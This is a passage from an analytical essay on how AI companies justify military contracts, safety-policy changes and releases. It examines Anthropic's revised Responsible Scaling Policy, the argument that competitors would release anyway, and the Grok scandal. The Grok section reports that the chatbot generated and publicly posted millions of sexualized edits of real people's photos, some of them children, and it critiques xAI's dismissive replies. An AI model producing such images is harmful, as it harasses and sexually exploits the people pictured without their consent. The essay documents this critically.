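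The statement gives much less detail about the uses Anthropic allows. Amodei did not estimate the harm AI-assisted operational planning might do, or discuss civilians in other countries whom a mistake could kill. He opposed mass surveillance at home and supported lawful foreign intelligence work, but did not explain what limits should protect foreigners. Anthropic stated limits on what its cause justifies, but did not show that the uses within those limits do more good than harm.

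OpenAI signed its own agreement the day after Amodei's statement. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools" and that potential adversaries were building AI into their own systems. It ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, controlling the safeguards itself, and involving its security-cleared staff. This defense is stronger than an appeal to national security alone because some of it can be checked. For example, engineers could test OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device itself.

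But the contract is weaker than the red lines. OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons altogether, while the contract language it published rules this out only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On February 28, OpenAI wrote that the contract made explicit that mass domestic surveillance was not a lawful use. Two days later it added language about personal data that the government buys from commercial brokers, to make its principles "as clear as possible". The quick amendment suggests that OpenAI was willing to respond to criticism but had been too confident in the first version. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Altman later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal.

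In April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for any lawful government purpose. A spokesperson said the company was proud to provide AI services "in support of national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Under the agreement, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, said that Google would also have to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use.

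The best argument for "any lawful use" is that government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department. But the law may not yet cover what AI makes possible. Amodei pointed out that the US government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Dobrygowski (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play* that such questions are too important to leave to technology executives, whichever side they take, and that democratically elected governments should regulate. On that view, the arrangement is fair only if the people at risk have had a say, which neither a company's red lines nor a confidential contract gives them.

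In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the heads of seven companies with such agreements, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Warren (2026) observed that nobody can assess the safeguards without seeing the full contracts, which neither the companies nor the department had released. She also asked for evidence that the public statements lack: whether a company's staff can see what the department does with its model, whether its safety researchers would learn of a use beforehand or only afterwards, and whether the company can stop a use that crosses a red line. A company that can neither see nor stop a use has little basis for claiming that the gain exceeds the harm.

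### Safety records as credit

Companies often support an appeal to a higher cause by citing their own good record. This technique is called the ledger, in which good acts offset bad ones. In the post that accompanied its new principles, Google mentioned more than 300 research papers on responsibility and safety and a transparency report it had published every year since 2019. It also took credit for being among the first organizations to publish AI principles, in 2018, although the new principles replaced those.

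A developer's good record is relevant when it makes a claim about the current release more likely to be true. If a developer has twice delayed a model after a bad test, and the same people reviewed the new model, that is a reason to believe them when they report that it passed. The record is most informative if the earlier decisions were similar, required the company to give something up, and left evidence that outsiders can check. It is less informative if the people who made those decisions have left or lost the power to stop a release.

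A company's good record is irrelevant when the company uses it to excuse a deployment. Three hundred safety papers don't make an unsafe product safer unless the company used their methods in that product. Years of honest bookkeeping don't entitle a charity's treasurer to one theft, although they are a fair reason to doubt an unproven accusation. Similarly, a bad record can justify closer inspection of a new model but does not show that the model is dangerous.

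Amodei wrote in his statement that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is evidence that Anthropic takes competition with China seriously, but not that Claude is reliable enough for military planning. Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms is more relevant, because it concerned the uses in dispute and the company held to it under threat. According to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the department confirmed on March 4 that it had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The refusal shows that Anthropic was willing to act on its two limits, though it doesn't prove that the motive was pure, since a public stand can also attract customers and staff.

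OpenAI made a similar appeal to past restraint, saying it had held back from classified work because it did not feel its safeguards were ready. If internal records confirm this, it is better evidence of care than published safety papers, since OpenAI would have turned down the same kind of deployment for lack of the same kind of safeguards. An overseer should then ask what was missing and when OpenAI fixed it. OpenAI's account is convincing if it finished the missing safeguards before Anthropic's talks collapsed, but not if the only change was that a competitor had dropped out.

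### How OpenAI writes about ethics and safety

The public learns about a company's record partly through the words the company chooses. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how OpenAI's vocabulary changed between December 2015 and July 2025. They collected 424 articles from its website and 30 research publications, chosen from a set of 180 because they used some form of the word "ethics". They counted terms for 75 concepts, used software to group phrases with similar meanings, and then read the relevant documents. The table gives some of their counts for the website.

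| Term, including variants | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 30 | 27 | 64 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 11 | 9 | 45 | 203 | 386 |
| Alignment (making AI do what people intend) | 2 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 |
| Benefit humanity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Of the 424 articles, 16 (3.8%) used any form of "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The word was more common in the research publications, appearing in 31 of 180 (17.2%). The article that used it most was about a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used "ethics" in the text.

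Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI narrowed its discussion of ethics to safety and risk, which favors technical problems over questions of justice and gives communities affected by AI less of a voice. They call this ethics-washing, which usually means using ethical language to improve a reputation without letting ethics constrain decisions.

The counts show that OpenAI's vocabulary changed, but they don't show ethics-washing. A company that hardly uses the word "ethics" is unlikely to be using it as cover, although safety language could serve the same purpose. A company can also treat people fairly without using the word. To show ethics-washing, researchers would have to compare OpenAI's words with its decisions, which Wilfley and colleagues leave to future work. They studied only OpenAI, so the pattern may be common to the industry. Raw counts can also mislead. They rise when a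 company publishes more, and mentions of "policy" on OpenAI's site peaked in 2017 mostly because the word is a technical term in machine learning.

The figures for "benefit humanity" are the most relevant to appeals to mission. Even in 2024, the phrase and its variants appeared only 18 times on the site, compared with 687 mentions of safety, so OpenAI does not seem to have relied heavily on that wording. But a count of one phrase would miss many appeals to the mission, including some in the words OpenAI later used for Sora 2. It also can't distinguish a slogan from a sentence that goes on to say how much harm would be too much. Someone has to read the sentences to make that distinction, and a second reader has to agree with the classification.

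## The argument that competitors would go ahead anyway

A developer that appeals to a higher cause by claiming that its release will do some good can also argue that holding back would achieve nothing, because competitors would release something similar anyway. This argument combines the techniques of necessity ("we have no real choice") and comparison, in which the developer weighs its own contribution against everyone else's ("we add little").

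A burglar can't excuse a break-in by showing that another burglar was about to rob the same house. But similar reasoning is legitimate in other settings. For example, an economist might point out that if a country closes a steelworks and the customers switch to a dirtier plant abroad, total pollution may rise.

Marginal risk is the risk that one release adds to what already exists, for example from competitors' models. It is the right measure for predicting what a single decision will change, but a poor guide to whether the total risk is acceptable, especially if every developer uses it.

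### The premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competitors will deploy similar systems whatever we do.
2. If we held back, the total risk would not fall.
3. Our presence improves the outcome, for example because we are more careful and others copy us.
4. So we may proceed.

Competitors often do release something comparable eventually, but less often as soon or as widely. By waiting, a developer whose rivals are six months behind can give regulators and security teams six months to prepare.

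Even if competitors would go ahead anyway, it doesn't follow that another developer's deployment adds no danger, just as a fifth car on a foggy road adds danger even if the other four would have driven anyway.

If the third premise is true, holding back would increase the risk, and the developer may even have a duty to go ahead. But every developer has an interest in believing that it is more careful than its competitors, and that can't be true of all of them.

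Some people would reject the conclusion even if all three premises were true. Most of us think a soldier should not shoot a prisoner, even if another soldier would do it instead. The conclusion also doesn't specify how to proceed. A developer that feels it can't leave the race may still be able to delay a launch, restrict who gets the model or spend more on safeguards.

### Five developers with a 1% risk each

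Suppose five developers each release a model, and each model has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Each developer can truthfully say that the risk would be about 3.9% without its model, so its own release adds only about one percentage point. If all five go ahead on that basis, the public faces nearly five times the risk that each developer says it adds.

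It is reasonable to assume that accidents at one developer are independent of those at its competitors. For example, no competitor would have caused the attack on Hugging Face if OpenAI had not run its test.

The competitor argument is usually better for misuse than for accidents. Suppose a single group wants to build a weapon, and access to any one of the five models would give it a 1% chance of success. If a second model would not help the group further, the total risk is 1% whether there are five models or one. Each developer can then correctly say that it adds nothing, although the five together create the whole 1%. Real misuse probably falls between this case and that of accidents, because every extra model gives the group another set of safeguards to try to get around.

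In the same example, if the risks are independent, a fifth developer adds about one percentage point to the total. For the third premise to hold, its entry would have to lower the total, which means cutting the risk from each of the other four models from 1% to less than about 0.75%. If its entry makes the others hurry instead, the total rises by more than the risk it adds itself.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

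Anthropic has set out the competitor argument in unusual detail. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven others followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The views in it are their own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required certain safeguards once a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In version 2.2 (2025), the company described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not yet protect such a model against theft, it would pause training on any equally or more capable model. If temporary measures failed, it would withdraw a deployed model or, where theft was the danger,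 delete the model's weights.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised that in this case it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

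Williams and Freund trace how this clause expanded. The 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was likely to lead to imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any developer that crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the new version, 3.0, it explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting alone can't produce the result they all want. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was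 likely enough to prepare for.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws a model if it can't provide the required safeguards | Anthropic commits to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for more capable future models | Requirements for Anthropic | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever competitors do |
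| Safety goals | Set by the thresholds | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk, including from some models that only staff use |
| Outside review | An annual check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The annual check, plus review of a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions |

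In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company, since a RAND report had found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

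Only some of these reasons support the competitor argument. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, that is a reason to doubt a threshold, but it doesn't show that pausing is pointless. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless the company could show otherwise. Williams and Freund report a better reason for changing the rule: the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold that triggered burdensome requirements.

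Version 3.0 also contains a procedure for the competitor argument. It applies if Anthropic concludes that the risk from such systems across the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. The Risk Report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy. Anthropic also promised to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

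These requirements are valuable because they make Anthropic write the argument down, where outsiders can check it. But Anthropic decides whether marginal risk played a "major" role. It also defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes the first premise instead of establishing it.

### Who has to prove what

An appendix to version 3.0 lists the situations in which Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Another is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then delay until it matched them. If a single competitor has a better safeguard that is no more burdensome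 to adopt, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The new policy reverses the burden of proof. Under the old footnote, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if it had grounds for thinking that a rival was reckless. Now it has to wait only if it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Anthropic warned in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In those cases it can now continue, whereas it had to hold back under the old policy.

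The condition about careful rivals is also hard to meet. If there are four rivals, and each has an independent 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four have them is 41%. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, and would release the other companies too if they copied the clause.

### Changes up to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as the latest on its policy page, last updated on December 2. The change log in that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the intervening changes.

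Version 3.1, of April 2, made explicit that Anthropic might pause in situations the appendix does not cover. Under the current text, the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This statement of intent has no trigger, so it is hard to see what would count as breaking it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review and approve the reviewers. This is a more substantial check because someone other than the chief executive can now start a review.

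Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed access to unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, and required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version.

Anthropic also revised the threshold for automated AI research, which determines whether a model is "highly capable". A model would not cross it if AI tools only kept overall progress steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without them. Anthropic said it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That is a reasonable aim, but a threshold that models reach later also postpones mandatory outside review and the commitments to delay.

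The threshold may already matter. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In November, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). An overseer should ask which part, because that could determine whether outside review becomes mandatory.

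### GovAI researchers on both sides

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and they doubted that a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable but still justified the release would get the same reaction. They feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without copying the new transparency, and noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

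In the policy's favor, they argued that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why and add other measures. They thought this third option was the best. They also observed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they welcomed the reporting on models that only staff use.

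Anthropic has since met at least one of the Roadmap's goals. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reports that on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards. So a nonbinding goal can still lead to completed work, although Anthropic judged the result itself and had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching.

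Williams and Freund based their sharpest criticism on Anthropic's own reasoning. If no company can be careful alone without losing ground to competitors, they argued, then Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind every company. They acknowledged that the political climate made this difficult, but thought Anthropic was doing less than its argument called for.

A developer's support for industry-wide rules can help show whether its argument about competitors is a reason or an excuse. If it sincerely regrets having to keep up with careless rivals, it should want rules that restrain every developer. A developer that only wants an excuse has less to gain from such rules, because they would take the excuse away. This test is imperfect because a large company may also favor rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

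Anthropic has since moved toward what they asked for. In September, Amodei called for governments and companies to slow the pace of AI together. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include audits, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A skeptic can point out that the September essay came nearly seven months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February. Amodei attributed the timing to the recent acceleration in AI and the attack on Hugging Face, both of which came after February.

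### Whether the old policy was a promise

Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the situation it feared, so it did not release a model that violated the old version. Critics instead accuse it of breaking a promise. That charge depends on whether the old policy was a promise, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Mowshowitz collected much of the complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. He said some had also stated at events that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. These are Habryka's recollections of private conversations.

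In a written exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the passage committing the company to pause whenever its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger maintained that this reply had described the conditions without promising that they would never change. That reading is possible, but someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know whether it will, and nothing in Hubinger's reply suggested that the answer might change.

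Anthropic used similar language in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an official page responding to the British government. It said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A reader could fairly have concluded that the commitment did not depend on competitors.

Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and a careful reader of version 2.2 could find the escape clause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment all along, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was consistent. Most of the critics do not think Anthropic should have kept the rule. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thought that people who break promises should still answer for it. Mowshowitz thought it more honest to drop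 the commitment openly than to break it quietly later.

The complaint is strongest for people who relied on the 2023 version of the policy, when the exception was narrow. The competitor argument may justify the new policy, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic let people believe in a firmer commitment than it had made, and it wouldn't excuse doing so. Employees and supporters may have made career decisions based on that belief.

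### Clauses at other companies

Other developers have written versions of the same argument into their frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was more demanding than Anthropic's old footnote in some respects. It let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition would stop the two companies from undercutting each other in turn, but it would still let OpenAI be only slightly more protective than a very careless rival.

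In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This clause is much looser, since it doesn't specify how many others would have to decline to adopt them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 included the comparison in its definition of the highest risk level, which a model reached only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on Meta's list. A model that only matched what people could already do with other tools might not qualify, however dangerous those tools were, so Meta did not need a separate escape clause for that level. Comparison is a sensible way to measure what a model adds, but a reader could easily mistake a low rating for a finding that the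 model is safe.

Companies revise these documents often, so an overseer should judge a release by the version in force that day, and keep a copy.

### How a moving baseline drifts

Comparing each new model with what is already available can also let the tolerated risk grow over several releases. Suppose developers tolerate any model whose risk is no more than 10% above the last level that everyone accepted. If the first model has a risk of 1%, the next can have a risk of 1.1%, the next 1.21%, and so on. After ten steps the tolerated risk is 1.1¹⁰ times the original, or about 2.6%, without anyone having approved an increase of more than a tenth at once or decided that 2.6% was acceptable.

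The risk might not rise this way, since safeguards can also improve and each step could lower it. But if it did, the rule would allow every step. A fixed limit of 1.5% would block the fifth, which would bring the risk to 1.61%.

A developer can avoid this by comparing new models with those available on a fixed date instead of those currently on the market. Anthropic does this in part of version 3.4. Its threshold for new kinds of weapons is whether a model could replace experts whom a team would otherwise need, and in a footnote Anthropic suggests judging this against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, a competitor's reckless release in 2026 would not make Anthropic's next model look safer.

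### Would a fixed limit help the careless?

The usual reply is that a fixed limit binds only the companies that accept it. If the most careful developer stops at 1.5%, customers, researchers and investors may move to a developer that doesn't stop. The total risk could then be higher than if the careful developer had carried on, and the careful developer would have less influence over what happened next.

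The argument is sometimes right, depending on how long the pause lasts and how close the competitors are. A week's delay would hardly change who leads, but a two-year pause might end a company. Companies sometimes want the argument to justify more than it does. It is a reason against one company stopping on its own, but not against having a limit, announcing when the company exceeds it, or asking a government to enforce it on everyone.

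Anthropic tested part of this argument in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

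So a leading developer can slow down alone, at least for a while, and "we have no real choice" is too strong. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after the news, though one morning of trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. Parekh also noted that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, but that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap is consistent with a real collective action problem, because a company that believed in one would do less alone than it asked of everyone, but it is also consistent with a company preferring to make only small sacrifices.

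After the February change, Mowshowitz had written that he expected Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse for going ahead, however risky that was, and that an extended and costly pause would prove him wrong. Saying so in advance made his criticism testable, though people can still disagree about whether six weeks counts as extended.

### Evidence for each premise

| Premise | What would support it | What would count against it |
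|---|---|---|
| Competitors will deploy regardless | They have comparable models in testing and kept to schedule when this developer last delayed | They slowed down when this developer did, or a law will soon bind them |
| Holding back would not reduce the total risk | Tests show that the model gives dangerous users little that released models don't | The main danger is an accident in the developer's own systems, or the model is clearly ahead |
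| Our presence improves the outcome | Competitors adopted safeguards because this developer had them | Competitors brought forward their launches because of this developer's releases |
| So we may proceed | The developer has said what total risk would make it stop | No level of total risk would change the decision |

Developers support the third premise least well, although Anthropic has offered some evidence for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and some companies have built filters against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's. The timing fits Anthropic's claim that it influenced other developers, but the British government was also asking companies for such policies, so they might have written them anyway.

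In his November essay, Amodei describes a more specific mechanism. He asks recruits who accept a job to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. An overseer could check this by asking those companies. Amodei also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", which raises the risk that the example is supposed to lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. That is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are far from adequate. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without leading, though with less influence, so Anthropic also has to show that the influence it gains by leading justifies speeding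 up the field.

Competitors' behavior during the training delay, from November to January, could provide some evidence about the first premise. If they keep to their schedules or speed up, Anthropic's claim that they would go ahead regardless becomes more credible. If some of them announce delays of their own, a longer pause may put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it feared. Either result would be more informative if the competitors had published their planned dates beforehand.

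## Condemning the critics

A developer accused of breaching a norm can attack its critics' motives or record instead of answering the accusation. A company might say that a journalist wants clicks, that a regulator wants power, or that a competitor pays the campaigners. Even if such a claim is true, the critics' objection may still be right.

The technique seems uncommon in carefully drafted statements, and few of the corporate replies that Maher, Neumann and Slot Lykke studied used it. Executives who post on social media without a lawyer's review are often less restrained.

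### When a critic's motives matter

Suppose an engineer leaves a developer for a competitor and says that her old employer ignored safety warnings. Listeners have to take her word for it, so her new job is a good reason to want corroboration. If she instead publishes a prompt that makes the old employer's model explain how to build a bomb, anyone can try the prompt, so her job hardly matters. If she argues that the employer's published test results contradict its safety framework, her job doesn't matter at all, because readers can compare the two documents.

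A critic's interest can affect a measurement if the critic chooses which results to publish. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of failing any one test by bad luck. A hostile critic who runs 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure, and could publish only the failures. The developer is entitled to ask how many tests the critic ran, but that is a question about the evidence, and the critic can answer it by publishing all 20 results.

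A critic's record is relevant if the critic has used the same method before and it misled people. Accusing the critic of hypocrisy is a weaker response. A competitor that publishes no safety tests has little standing to complain that a developer published too few, but customers of both companies still need the tests.

### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, when xAI also owned X, users began replying to photos of women with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis, and the account posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the photos were children. DiResta and Szóka (2026), in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability*, point out that the images appeared among the replies to the victim, so each notification was a new instance of harassment.

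Interest rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, according to the *New York Times* report *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Between then and January 8, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. Several groups estimated how many were sexualized. The table combines the *Times* report with Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

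| Who counted | What they examined | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | Images the Grok account posted in one 24-hour period | About 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| *The New York Times* | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, sorted by AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, or 41% of all posts |
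| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit | A random sample of 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 | Just over 3 million sexualized images of men, women or children, or about 65% |

The estimates are roughly consistent. Oh's hourly rate would give about 1.4 million images over nine days, and the nonprofit's total is higher partly because it also counted men and children. It also classified people in swimwear as sexualized. None of these methods could establish whether the person pictured had consented, so the totals probably include some harmless images, such as users' edits of their own photos.

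The nonprofit had reason to dislike Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A judge dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Readers who distrust the nonprofit can use the *Times* figure instead, which is lower but still very large. The nonprofit also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. It based this on 101 such images in its sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. xAI was in a much better position to count, but neither it nor X responded to the *Times*.

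### How xAI and Musk responded

In early January, X's Safety account warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). This put the responsibility on users. X suspended some of them, and in July xAI sued one, as Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026) reports.

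Journalists who emailed xAI received an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies." Lorenz (2026), in *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?*, wrote on January 6 that this was xAI's only official response. This is a clear example of condemning the critics, because xAI sent every reporter the same words, whether their story was right or wrong. Many news outlets then reported that Grok had apologized, although nobody at the company had. Lorenz objected that these apologies were only text the chatbot generated when users prompted it, and that it generated defiant replies for other users.

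On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. xAI said it wanted to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but identifying the requester through a subscription doesn't establish that the person in the photo consents. DiResta and Szóka note that Google had switched off image generation in Gemini after it produced absurd historical pictures, and that Musk could have done the same while xAI built better safeguards.

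As British politicians threatened action, Musk wrote that Britain wanted "any excuse for censorship" and had become a "fascist state", according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). On January 14 he said he was not aware of any "naked underage images" and blamed "adversarial hacking". His statement that he was unaware of naked images could be true without answering the complaint, because Reuters had found images of minors stripped down to swimwear, as The Star's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) reports.

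X announced stronger restrictions the same day. It said the Grok account would no longer edit images to put real people in revealing clothing for any user. It also blocked users from generating such images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", without naming the jurisdictions. A week later Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still generated sexual content in private.

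X's own rules already banned these images. They prohibit content that "sexually objectifies an individual without their consent", and X claimed zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, including in AI-generated media. The company had also joined StopNCII, a scheme that helps people block intimate images of themselves. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the Grok images violated X's terms. So critics could appeal to X's own rules. X's block was also narrower than those rules, which ban the images even where they are legal.

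### What "censorship" meant

Musk's complaint resembles a serious argument against one remedy, blocking X in Britain. Governments sometimes use child protection as a pretext for controlling speech, and a block would have cut off a great deal of lawful speech. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, acknowledged in February that blocking a website could affect freedom of expression and that it was unlikely to do so routinely. X could have avoided the question of a block by switching off one image feature.

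DiResta and Szóka argue that the word "censorship" mixes three claims. Someone who uses it may mean that speech is being suppressed, which is a factual claim, or that the suppression is illegal, or that it is wrong because it violates the values behind free speech.

The factual claim is true whenever anyone removes an image, but it settles very little. The legal claim fails for a platform that enforces its own rules, because the US First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. American law on the images themselves is more complicated. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that involve no real child, but several federal appeals courts have since held that sexual images made by altering pictures of real children are not protected speech. Six state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate images without consent, and the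 US Supreme Court has not ruled on such laws.

Defending the moral claim would require arguing that free speech should include publishing an undressed picture of a stranger who objects. DiResta and Szóka think Musk avoided that argument by relying on the moral weight of a word that was accurate only in its factual sense. This analysis of the reply is useful because it does not depend on Musk's motives.

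DiResta and Szóka's legal point applies better to a platform's moderation than to Musk's remark, which was about a government. A British ban would have been state action, though British law would have governed it. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated one, was already a crime in Britain. DiResta and Szóka also call Musk's supporters "fanboys", an insult that doesn't affect their analysis.

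### What courts and regulators have found since

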